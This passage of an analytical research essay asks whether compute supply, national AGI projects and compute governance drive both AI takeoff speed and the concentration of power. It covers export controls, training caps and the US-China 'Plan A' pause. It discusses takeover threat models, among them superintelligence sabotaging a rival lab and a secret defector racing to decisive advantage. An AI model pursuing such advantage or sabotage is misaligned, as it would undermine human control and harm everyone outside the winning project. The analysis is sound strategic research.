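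Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude had made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points that Claude models gained after February 2025, this comes to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true gain per point may be further below the threshold. But they think the gain per point has been growing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

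Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows that progress could run away even if research tasks are complements. His baseline σ of 0.61 measures how easily one research task can replace another, so it isn't directly comparable with the estimates above. For this to happen in his model, AI must keep taking over more kinds of task and keep doing more work per unit of compute. Without the efficiency gains, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and the tasks that still need humans limit progress if only efficiency grows.

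For each kind of improvement, Tadepalli estimates how many times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress keeps accelerating only if both numbers exceed 1. He estimates 3.45 for the range of tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency, and progress keeps accelerating in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this share isn't a probability, because the data are too noisy. The model also covers only the compute used to run AI researchers, so even a favourable result wouldn't show that they had enough chips for their experiments.

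More compute would speed up takeoff in nearly all of these models. The size of the effect is still very uncertain, and the best attempt to measure it directly produced two opposite results.

### Algorithms that need large clusters

Compute may limit software progress in another way, if the best new methods help mainly in large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with and without some of the main improvements made since 2012. Most of the improvements saved a little compute, in about the same proportion at every size they tried. Together, these reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

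The big exception was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the reduction in compute is 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more in larger runs, adds a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain that Gundlach and colleagues can account for. For someone with a very small training budget, the total gain over the same period might be only 20-fold.

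An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), fitted statistical models to published results and concluded instead that changes in how performance scales had made a negligible contribution. The newer evidence has the advantage of coming from controlled experiments. But the largest transformer in those experiments had only 29 million parameters, so a small error in the measured trend would become very large at the scale of a modern model.

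If large runs are essential, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would run out of useful improvements sooner. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability is C = min(A, T) × T, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, improving *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but improving it further to 1,000 adds nothing without more compute.

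They also offer a less restrictive explanation. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they knew their runs would soon grow. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at their current size.

The consequences for polarity are clearer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that if the benefit of new methods depends on scale, the gain from the same discoveries can grow with a developer's compute budget. If two companies read the same paper, the one with the larger cluster would benefit more. Gundlach and colleagues argue that this has already happened, and that a small developer might not recognise an important method because it could look unimpressive in a small test. Openness would then do less to keep small developers competitive.

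### Who holds the chips

Five companies own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Another Epoch AI summary gives lower figures, about two-thirds and 60%, but the same trend. Google alone has around 25% of all the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* If a takeoff needed a quarter of the world's supply, Google might be the only company that could attempt it with its own chips.

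The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic get nearly all their compute from the large cloud companies, and Google's chips serve outside customers as well as its own AI projects. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most resources (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Renting makes the use of compute less concentrated than its ownership. But if a takeoff begins, owners could cut off a customer or take back their chips for their own AI.

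AI compute is most concentrated when measured by country. The five largest owners are all American, so American companies own at least 71% of it, and the rest of the world, including all Chinese companies, owns at most 29%. Visuals for Humans' *Who Owns the Future?* says the United States hosts roughly 75%. That figure describes where the chips are rather than who owns them, and it comes from a data-graphics site, so it is only a rough guide.

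Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are spending enormous sums on new AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Visuals for Humans. This spending makes it harder for smaller owners to catch up.

Compute has become both more plentiful and more concentrated. The total supply grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. At that rate, it would have grown about eightfold between early 2024 and the end of 2025. Over the same period, the five companies' share rose by eight percentage points. Use of compute may also be getting more concentrated, since Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole.

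### One cause or two

That recent trend is the best argument for treating hardware supply as a single cause, and the covariance formula shows how much depends on it. Suppose the amount of compute affects only speed and its distribution affects only polarity. If half of all futures have plentiful compute and half have concentrated compute, and half of all takeoffs are fast and half are unipolar, then:

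phi = effect of amount on speed × effect of concentration on polarity × phi between amount and concentration

If both effects are +0.6, phi is 0.36 times the correlation between the amount of hardware and its concentration. If that correlation is zero, hardware explains none of the link between speed and polarity, however strong the two effects are. If it is 0.5, phi is 0.18. For phi to reach the 0.30 found in the seven takeover stories, the correlation would have to be about 0.83, which is very strong.

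Two years of figures can't establish a correlation like that, because they come from a single history in which both quantities happened to rise. The two could plausibly move in opposite directions. A shortage could concentrate compute because the richest companies would outbid everyone else, and a glut could spread it by making chips cheap. A larger supply also lets more projects reach the minimum compute they need, so its effect on polarity works against the usual pairing of fast takeoff with concentrated power.

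The distribution of compute is a better candidate by itself. Combining several developers' chips leaves fewer rivals and allows larger training runs, which would matter more if new methods need scale. But the gain in speed is limited. If five equal developers combined their compute, their largest run could be five times as big, equal to about 13 months of growth at the usual rate. They would get this benefit only once, and would lose whatever they gained from competing and trying different ideas. For concentration alone to produce a phi of 0.30, with an effect of +0.6 on polarity, it would have to raise the chance of a fast takeoff from 25% to 75%, which a single fivefold increase in compute seems unlikely to do.

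Hardware supply is therefore better treated as two causes, each mainly affecting a different outcome. They could act as one if a company invented a far better chip and kept it for itself, since that would increase both the world's compute and the company's share of it. Google is the closest existing example, since about three-quarters of its compute comes from chips it designed. But it also rents compute to outside customers, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of its chips in 2026.

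## State involvement in AI development

A government, unlike an AI company, can order competitors to combine their chips, staff and secrets. That would leave fewer powers at the end of a takeoff, and the combined project might also finish sooner. This kind of state involvement could therefore contribute to both a fast takeoff and a single winner, but other kinds have very different effects.

### Paying, supervising and taking over

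States can fund AI research or buy systems from companies. They can supervise private laboratories, for example by testing models or setting security standards. They can also create a single national or multinational project and move the most advanced work into it.

Only the single project directly reduces the number of developers. Government money can keep a struggling company competing, or help the leading company get further ahead if it wins the biggest contract. Supervision leaves the companies separate, and a regulator could even use it to keep their capabilities close. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson suggest one such rule in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). The leading project would have to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they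 were extra chips, now grows more than tenfold a year, so the buyers would be less than a year behind. If progress became ten times as fast, they would be about five weeks behind.

That rule and outright nationalisation are both forms of state involvement, but they have opposite effects on how concentrated power becomes. The argument that one variable explains both takeoff speed and concentration of power therefore has to rely on the single project.

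### One Western project or several

In what they call a rough research note, Hadshar and Davidson ask what would change if the West had one AGI project instead of several. Their best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power, but they are more confident that nobody should be sure either way.

A single project could make faster progress, mainly because it could use all the compute now divided among several companies. But it would probably be more bureaucratic, and with fewer independent teams it might produce fewer new ideas. China might also try to slow the project down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where a large share of the world's advanced chips are made. Or China might respond by centralising its own AI development. In that case, the American lead could stay the same, or shrink if China merged its companies more efficiently.

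Merging companies also takes time. Suppose a merger stops all progress for six months, after which the combined project works 1.5 times as fast as the leading company did. If *T* months of work remain at the old pace, the merger saves time only if:

6 + T ÷ 1.5 < T

So *T* has to be more than 18 months for the merger to save time. If a government merged the companies with a year of work left, they would finish two months later than if it had left them alone. The numbers are invented, but any merger that causes an initial delay helps long projects more than short ones.

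A state that wanted to shorten the takeoff itself would therefore probably have to act before it began. The same 1.5-fold gain would cut a one-year takeoff to eight months and a three-year takeoff to two years, which is still slow. Both are far longer than the few weeks that would most clearly favour a single winner.

A single project might even choose a slower takeoff. If pooling compute gave the United States a longer lead over China, the project could have time to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work would be especially valuable. That would produce a slow takeoff with one dominant project, much like Kokotajlo's scenario. However, Hadshar and Davidson warn that a government that had centralised AI to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, even if its lead gave it enough time.

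The effect on security is uncertain too. A single project could use the government's best protection and would have fewer separate systems to defend. But it would also be a more valuable target, so spies would try harder and perhaps start earlier. If it grew larger than all the companies it replaced, it could have more employees and buildings for spies to infiltrate.

The effect on power is much clearer. One project would have more resources than any of the companies it replaced, and there would be no rival laboratory with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best AI cheaply, or at all, so everyone outside would have weaker systems. It would probably also work more closely with the government than several companies could, since there is only one president. That would give the project access to resources beyond AI and make it and the government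 less independent of each other.

The government could soften some of this by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, or by banning the project from political lobbying. But leaders can reverse such policies, especially once the project has become very powerful. A company with rivals, by contrast, must keep selling good products to survive, whatever its leaders prefer.

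### A clear effect on polarity and an unclear one on speed

In the covariance formula, a single Western project therefore has an effect on polarity whose sign is fairly clear and an effect on takeoff speed whose sign is not. Suppose half of all futures contain such a project, half of all takeoffs are fast and half end with one dominant project worldwide. If centralising raises the chance of one dominant project from 30% to 70%, its effect on polarity is +0.4. Phi is then 0.08 if centralising makes a fast takeoff 20 percentage points more likely, and −0.08 if it makes one 20 points less likely. For phi to reach the 0.30 found in the seven takeover stories, centralising would have to raise the chance of a fast takeoff from 12.5% to 87.5%. Nothing in Hadshar and Davidson's analysis suggests an effect nearly that large.

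Even the effect on polarity depends on whether one counts projects or states. Suppose there are five serious American developers and four Chinese ones. If only the American companies merge, the number of projects falls from nine to five. If the Chinese companies also merge, it falls to two. The number of states is two in every case. A national project can therefore remove every domestic competitor and still leave a multipolar world.

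### Whether a national project would win

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the American government to take a leading role, whether or not it should. In *IV. The Project*, from his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028 and writes that no startup can handle superintelligence. He also expected poor security to let crucial discoveries reach the Chinese Communist Party within a year or two, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), and called superintelligence America's most important national defence project.

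His case for a lead is partly about safety. A country that was comfortably ahead could use some of its lead to make superintelligence safe, and could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war to prevent it. The United States would then have to intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses, and would have to care enough about safety to use its lead that way. They especially doubt that it would care enough, because the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right goals.

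Hadshar and Davidson accept that the government will want to be heavily involved, but they deny that this has to lead to a single project, because defence contracts and public-private partnerships might be enough. They don't think rising training costs will leave room for only one developer. If revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of building it, two projects can split the market and still cover their costs. American competition law also works against monopolies.

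Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue against a national race even on its supporters' own assumptions. They assume that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that rival states are rational and know this. China and Russia would then see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might attack its data centres before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping that the war would stay limited.

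A state could avoid much of this danger only if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence meant, couldn't detect the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. The first condition contradicts the reason for racing. The second is unlikely because the project would need enormous data centres. The third requires a close contest, which gives little reason to expect a single winner.

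Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to racing but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to a state, racing alone 3, a race between both 2, and holding back while the other races 0. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is better when:

4q > 3q + 2(1 − q)

That is true when *q* is above two-thirds. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing alone would be worth more than mutual restraint, say 5, and racing would be the better choice for every value of *q*. On these invented numbers, an announcement that cut Beijing's confidence in American restraint from 80% to 50% would make China race, so one national project could lead to a second. The two researchers think inspections could keep confidence high, because a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary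 commercial AI.

They also argue that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it improved military capability extremely quickly. If the improvement were gradual, other states would keep up or interfere. Here again, speed directly affects how concentrated power becomes. A national project wouldn't replace speed as an explanation, because it would need a fast takeoff to win outright.

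Forethought's *AGI and World Government* gives the best reason to think that state leadership affects how concentrated power becomes, even among takeoffs of the same length. A company nearing world domination would still be subject to a government that could monitor it and use the police or army to seize it, or threaten to. A government-run project would have no such authority above it. If the project's leaders did not share its model weights, other countries could still threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips. A multinational project would face fewer such threats because fewer countries would be outside it.

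In that scenario, whoever governs the project decides which instructions its AI follows, and so controls the more capable systems it builds next. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies, with temporary rules and fixed voting shares, to a single government. If we count projects, such a coalition would be as unipolar as a national monopoly, but several governments would share control of it. State control removes one obstacle to a single winner, but it doesn't cause the rapid gain in AI ability that the scenario needs.

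### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project is the obvious precedent for state involvement in AI development, and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme for AGI. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The US Army set up the project in August 1942 and tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945, a little under three years later.

State involvement clearly sped up the development of the atomic bomb. The American project employed more than 100,000 people and built huge plants for several methods of producing bomb material at once, because nobody knew which would work. No private company would have taken that risk in the middle of a war. Britain had started early but lacked the resources to continue alone, and joined the American effort in 1943. Germany divided its work among competing institutes and never built a working reactor. It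 also spent far less, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of centralising from the benefit of money.

Secrecy probably did less to speed up the work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted workers to know only what their own jobs required. The physicist Leo Szilard complained that this slowed the research, and J. Robert Oppenheimer insisted on freer discussion among the scientists at Los Alamos. Secrecy was better suited to protecting the American lead, but it failed at that too. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets a year or two.

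The Soviet Union tested that bomb on 29 August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted just over four years, about 1.4 times as long as the Manhattan Project had taken to build its first bomb. A lead that long should have favoured a single winner, by the earlier comparison of lead time with takeoff length. Katzke and Futerman (2025) write in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* that the bomb gave the United States unparalleled international influence. Yet it didn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own. In 1946 the United States had only a handful of bombs, and the Soviet Union had a very large army in Europe. Washington proposed international control of atomic energy that year in the Baruch Plan, but Moscow rejected it. President Kennedy put the chance of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis becoming a nuclear war at between one in three and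 even.

The Manhattan Project is the best historical example of a state making a technology arrive sooner while putting one power ahead. But it is a single case, famous partly because it succeeded, and the American monopoly was temporary. Superintelligence might secure a more lasting one because, unlike a bomb, it could design its successor or sabotage a rival's laboratory. However, a thief who copied a model's weights would have the finished system, whereas Soviet scientists who had the bomb's design still needed reactors and plutonium.

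### When fast progress brings in the state

Rapid AI progress could also cause state involvement. Governments have little reason to take over an industry that improves slowly, but might act within weeks if an AI system looked able to overturn the military balance. Forethought expects that if a private company builds AGI first, the government will step in and hurriedly set up a government-led project without other countries. The Centre for Future Generations makes a similar assumption in its arms-race scenario.

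Suppose half of all takeoffs are fast, and the state creates a single project in 60% of fast takeoffs but only 20% of slow ones. Suppose also that one power becomes dominant 60% of the time with such a project and 30% of the time without it. Fast takeoffs then end with one dominant power 48% of the time and slow ones 36% of the time, which gives a correlation (phi) of 0.12. The correlation disappears among futures with a single project and among futures without one. The project came after the change in speed and did not cause it, but this pattern makes it look like a common cause.

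State centralisation could instead be more likely in a slow takeoff, which would give officials years to pass laws and merge companies. A two-week takeoff might be over before they had agreed on who was in charge. If the state creates a single project in 20% of fast takeoffs and 60% of slow ones, phi becomes −0.12. Centralisation may be most likely at intermediate speeds, when progress is fast enough to frighten governments but still leaves them time to respond.

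Governments can also act on a forecast. The Manhattan Project began because scientists feared a German bomb, years before anyone had built one. Discoveries in physics led the state to get involved, and its involvement then sped up progress. Distinguishing cause from effect in AI would require knowing whether progress accelerated before or after the government took over, and whether progress after the takeover departed from its earlier trend.

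### Forty-three simulated races

Simulation games give some idea of when states intervene. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. In the standard game, two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. Each team chooses policies and research projects in secret or in public, and a facilitator decides what happens, sometimes with dice. The game leads up to "radically transformative AI", a level of technology that includes AGI.

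In most games, states raced indirectly by backing, funding or buying from companies. States competed directly in "a large minority" of games, and this often required attempts at nationalisation, which the facilitators defined to include public-private partnerships. Governments often tried to take over or partner with companies towards the end of the game, which fits the idea that advanced AI leads states to get involved. Complete nationalisation was more common in China. American companies usually entered partnerships in which the government provided military protection and the company kept the final decision about deploying the AI.

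Centralisation seldom produced one clear winner. Several teams often reached radically transformative AI on the final turn, and companies tended to side with their own governments. When one bloc was about to win, the other sometimes attacked it, as Katzke and Futerman would expect. American companies tended to do best in a rapid race when both governments mostly did not intervene, which is mild evidence against the view that state control speeds up development.

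However, the games are weak evidence about cause and effect because the rules produced some of these results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues deliberately made AI progress faster in the games than they expected in reality, so its pace is little evidence of how governments affect it. The facilitators made American nationalisation pass extra tests, such as one representing opposition in Congress, so its rarity partly reflects their view of American politics. They could also introduce a public breakthrough that let several teams catch up, which made multipolar endings more likely.

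The same three people helped design the game, ran the sessions and reported the results. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and relied on other notes and memory for the rest. Most players came from Europe or North America, and many worked in AI or were training to do so. A better test would randomly assign otherwise identical games to early, late or no nationalisation, and record how long AI took to go from human level to superintelligence.

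### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The United States has recently talked about AI as a race while keeping state involvement fairly light. Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but his administration has also allowed some exports of advanced chips to China. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, though they worry that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

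On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. This is weak supervision, because the government can't legally enforce the companies' promises. The companies also remain separate competitors.

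On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. The appointment puts an official in charge of AI policy without merging any companies, so for now it also counts as supervision. It would become centralisation only if the force gained control of the companies' chips, researchers or deployment decisions.

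The United States and China also agreed in late September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Talks between governments could lead to joint supervision or, much less probably, to a multinational project, but they don't themselves fund, supervise or centralise AI development. Their most immediate effect may be on trust, because a government that believes its rival will hold back has less reason to build a national project.

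## Government limits on computing power

A government with no AI project of its own can still influence who has enough chips to build one. It might use compute governance to slow everyone down, hold back one rival, or both, so it could plausibly affect takeoff speed and polarity.

### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why governments can control compute. It is detectable, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a chip can be in only one place, whereas any number of people can copy an algorithm or model weights. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and work out their computing capacity. Finally, very few firms make the chips.

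According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, only a few companies can design AI chips, such as Nvidia and Huawei, and only a few can manufacture them, such as TSMC, Intel and SMIC. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. A government that controls any of these steps can cut off many customers.

These advantages apply mainly to large clusters, and better algorithms weaken them over time. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today will need about 41 of the same chips five years from now. Inspectors would find a cluster that small much harder to detect.

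Control over chips also has no single effect on polarity. Sastry and colleagues discuss using it to spread compute across more countries or to pool compute in one joint project, and they warn that badly designed rules could centralise power. Each policy's effects therefore need to be assessed separately.

### Export controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and tightened the rules a year later. Each time, Nvidia designed weaker chips that met the new limits, first the H800 and then the H20.

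American policy changed direction several times in 2025. In January, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited chip sales to most of the world, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. In April, the Trump administration had also stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence, a decision it reversed in July. In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 if the government received 25% of the revenue, though Nvidia's newest chips remained off limits. By October 2026, the US government was tightening the rules again, this time on renting advanced chips in Asia.

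Chinese developers got chips throughout this period. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could sell legally until the 2023 rules. Smugglers brought in others, and in December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of banned Nvidia chips. After Washington allowed sales of the H20, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. There is no reliable public count of how many chips reached China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the United States at about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset and China at 15%.

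The gap between American and Chinese models seems to have narrowed during this time. The UK AI Security Institute's estimates of the lag for the best open models, which were Chinese, fell by two or three months between 2025 and July 2026.

The gap between American and Chinese models might have been even smaller without the controls, so the narrowing gap doesn't show that they failed. Chinese developers also learnt from published research and from the outputs of American models, while American companies were spending far more on chips. A model released in 2026 may have been trained on chips bought in 2024, so a policy that changes every few months can't be matched to the models it affected. The American government may also tighten the rules because Chinese models are catching up, so tighter rules would coincide with a smaller gap even if they worked. Zhipu AI has reportedly faced delays for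 lack of advanced chips, which suggests that shortages matter but doesn't show how large the overall effect is.

A better test would compare Chinese developers that stockpiled chips before an unexpected rule change with similar developers that didn't. Without such a test, the likely effects have to be inferred from how the controls work.

Export controls on chips probably have little effect on how fast AI takes off. If they divert chips from China and increase American developers' supply by an eighth, that equals about five weeks of growth when supply is growing 3.3-fold a year. If manufacturers instead make fewer chips because they have lost customers, American developers gain nothing. The United States could even decide to slow down if the controls made its lead safer.

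The effect on polarity could be larger if one counts states rather than companies. If each country pooled its compute in one project, and both projects had the same number of AI researchers, the earlier formula for research progress implies that a five-to-one compute advantage would make the American project between 2.2 and five times as fast as the other, depending on how severe the compute bottleneck is. A ten-to-one advantage would make it between 3.2 and ten times as fast, but would not change the number of rival American companies.

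If export controls make a fast takeoff 5 percentage points more likely and a single dominant state 30 points more likely, the covariance formula gives a phi of only 0.015, assuming the same even splits as before. The correlation is positive, which fits the usual pairing of fast takeoff with concentrated power, but export controls affect speed too little to explain much of that pairing.

### Caps and licences for large training runs

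Governments have mostly used the size of a training run to decide which models to scrutinize more closely. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance* describes such thresholds in an American executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, and in the EU's AI Act. The European threshold is 10²⁵ operations, about half of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Developers who exceed it must meet more requirements but can still train larger models.

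A real cap would have a much greater effect. Better algorithms contribute only a factor of three to the roughly 13.5-fold yearly growth in effective compute. If a cap stopped training compute from growing while algorithms kept improving, what is now a year's worth of progress would take about 2.4 years. Rivals would also catch up. A developer using a tenth of the permitted compute, and expanding its compute at the usual rate, would reach the cap in about 18 months.

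A cap that governments later lift could leave an overhang and so make takeoff faster. Gloor (2023), in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, considers the related argument that developers should scale up now to leave less room for a sudden jump later. Gloor replies that the argument works only if AI becomes transformative after developers are already spending as much as they are willing to. If it happens sooner, faster scaling mainly brings the danger forward. Gloor doesn't think anyone can be confident enough about the timing to rely on the argument.

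A simple simulation favours limits on training spending over limits on software research. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats AI capability as the sum of three quantities on a logarithmic scale: spending, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. Takeoff starts when the sum reaches a fixed level. If more of the growth before then comes from spending, more software improvements are left for the takeoff, and the larger training clusters can run more AI researchers to find them. Using up the room for extra spending three times as fast before takeoff raises the maximum speed of takeoff from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year, though the post stresses that these numbers are illustrative. In the model, pausing software research also makes takeoff faster, while a cap on training that let software research continue would make it slower.

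One commenter objected that the model treats potential spending as fixed, when it grows as the world makes more chips. Under any cap on the size of training runs, the overhang therefore keeps growing unless chip production is limited too.

Gloor accepts that caps would make the frontier more competitive but thinks people exaggerate how many newcomers would catch up. Large runs would still be expensive, and the cap could rise over time. Leading companies might also keep models they trained before the cap, or get permission for larger runs if they had a good safety record. Licensing only a few trusted companies to exceed the cap could therefore concentrate power, even if it slowed AI down as a uniform cap would.

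| Rule | Fast takeoff | One dominant project | Sign of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cap for everyone, kept in force | Less likely | Less likely | Positive |
| Larger runs for a few licensed companies, kept in force | Less likely | More likely | Negative |
| Same cap for everyone, lifted on one day | More likely | Less likely | Negative |

Only a uniform, lasting cap on computing power would make takeoff speed and concentration of power positively correlated, as the usual pairing requires, and it would have to be very effective to explain much of that correlation. To produce the phi of 0.30 found in the seven takeover stories, the cap would have to cut the chance of a fast takeoff and the chance of a single winner by about 55 percentage points each.

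### A pause negotiated by the United States and China

Countries could also agree on limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until it could be built safely. MIRI proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict large training runs and dangerous research.

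The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026, recommends a different deal, called Plan A. Kokotajlo, Greenblatt and their co-authors expect superintelligence in about 2030 without government action, and Plan A would delay it until 2040.

Under the plan described in ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, the United States and China stop developing new models in 2029, and most other countries join them by 2030. AI then improves in stages until it matches top human experts in 2035. The countries hold it at that level for about four years while researchers work on making it safe. All AI research is public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

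Each government would send inspectors to the other's data centres and chip factories. Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote some of the plan's text, reports an estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

The plan is a recommendation rather than a forecast. The people who proposed it put the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Before Trump and Xi met in September, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised against relying on the two leaders to slow AI or ruling out that they would.

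A deal might also collapse after both governments sign it. Astral Codex Ten points out that the START and New START nuclear treaties lasted for decades, while the 2015 Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years.

### A year's takeoff in two weeks, or less than a day

Plan A holds back software while the amount of compute keeps growing. Tom Davidson thinks this would make a breakdown of the plan extremely dangerous. His July 2026 reply for Forethought, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, compares the growing stock of chips to dry wood piling up while people keep a fire outside the city.

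His concern is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems doing AI research make progress accelerate sharply. He starts with the plan's growth rates for compute, which he gives in powers of ten:

- From 2030 to the start of 2033, compute grows by 0.7 powers of ten a year for three years, or 2.1 in total. That is about 126-fold, which he rounds to 100-fold.
- By 2040, it grows by another 0.7 + 6 × 0.2 = 1.9 powers of ten. That is about 79-fold, which he also rounds to 100-fold.

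According to Davidson, the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If compute has grown *C*-fold since 2030, then:

speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ C)

| When the deal breaks down | Growth in compute since 2030 | Speed-up | Length of a takeoff that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | None | 1 | 365 days |
| 2033 | 100-fold | 5² = 25 | 15 days |
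| 2040 | 10,000-fold | 5⁴ = 625 | 14 hours |

Davidson rounds the last speed-up to 600. Companies would also have published algorithms that the deal didn't allow them to use, so anyone who broke the deal could gain capability almost immediately by using them.

The fivefold figure is plausible for one tenfold increase in compute. It is close to what the earlier formula gives if compute is only a mild bottleneck and the number of AI researchers stays the same. But Davidson's calculation applies the figure four times, so a small error compounds. If each tenfold increase makes the explosion only three times as fast, an explosion that would have taken a year takes 41 days in 2033 and four and a half days in 2040.

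The comments on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raise the more basic objection that some research takes time however much compute is available. If an experiment needs a week to produce a result, extra chips won't produce it sooner. Epoch AI similarly warned in July 2026 that limits on how much research can happen in parallel might delay runaway progress even after AI has automated the work.

Even a little unavoidable waiting makes takeoff much longer. Suppose 5% of the original year, about 18 days, consists of steps that nobody can speed up. Takeoff then lasts about 32 days after a breakdown in 2033 and 19 days after one in 2040. That is still very fast, but much longer than 14 hours, and the extra seven years of chip production shorten takeoff by less than two weeks.

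Developers also might not go as fast as they could. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the plan, argues that both people and AIs would have some control over the pace. It also argues that a faster pace would not necessarily be more dangerous in this case, because researchers would have spent the pause learning how to make AI safe.

### Many contenders and one early defector

If the deal holds, takeoff is slow and power is more evenly shared. The plan gives the United States 35% of the world's compute in 2040, China 20% and everyone else 45%, compared with 80%, 8% and 12% before the deal. Together with public research, this should leave power divided among several companies and several states. The review of the plan puts the chance of such a multipolar result at about 70%.

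If the deal breaks down, takeoff is very fast, but many more companies and countries have the chips and methods to attempt it. Public research would have removed most of the leads companies have today. By itself, this would make a fast takeoff with several winners more likely.

Davidson worries that one project might secretly start early and become dominant before anyone stopped it. Fear of this could also tempt others to break the deal first. How much an early start helps depends on how long rivals take to notice and respond. If they start three days after the defector, they are behind by a fifth of a 15-day takeoff, and several projects might still finish close together. In a 14-hour takeoff, three days is about five times the length of the takeoff, so the defector has won before they start. But if unavoidable waiting stretches that takeoff to 19 days, the same delay is about a sixth of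 it. So if experiments are as slow as the objection claims, that affects who wins as well as how long takeoff lasts.

### Whether the fate of the deal is a common cause

A deal to limit computing power could succeed or fail, its fate would usually be settled before takeoff was over, and the outcome has an enormous effect on takeoff speed. This makes the outcome a candidate for a common cause of speed and polarity, but it is less clear that it affects polarity other than through speed.

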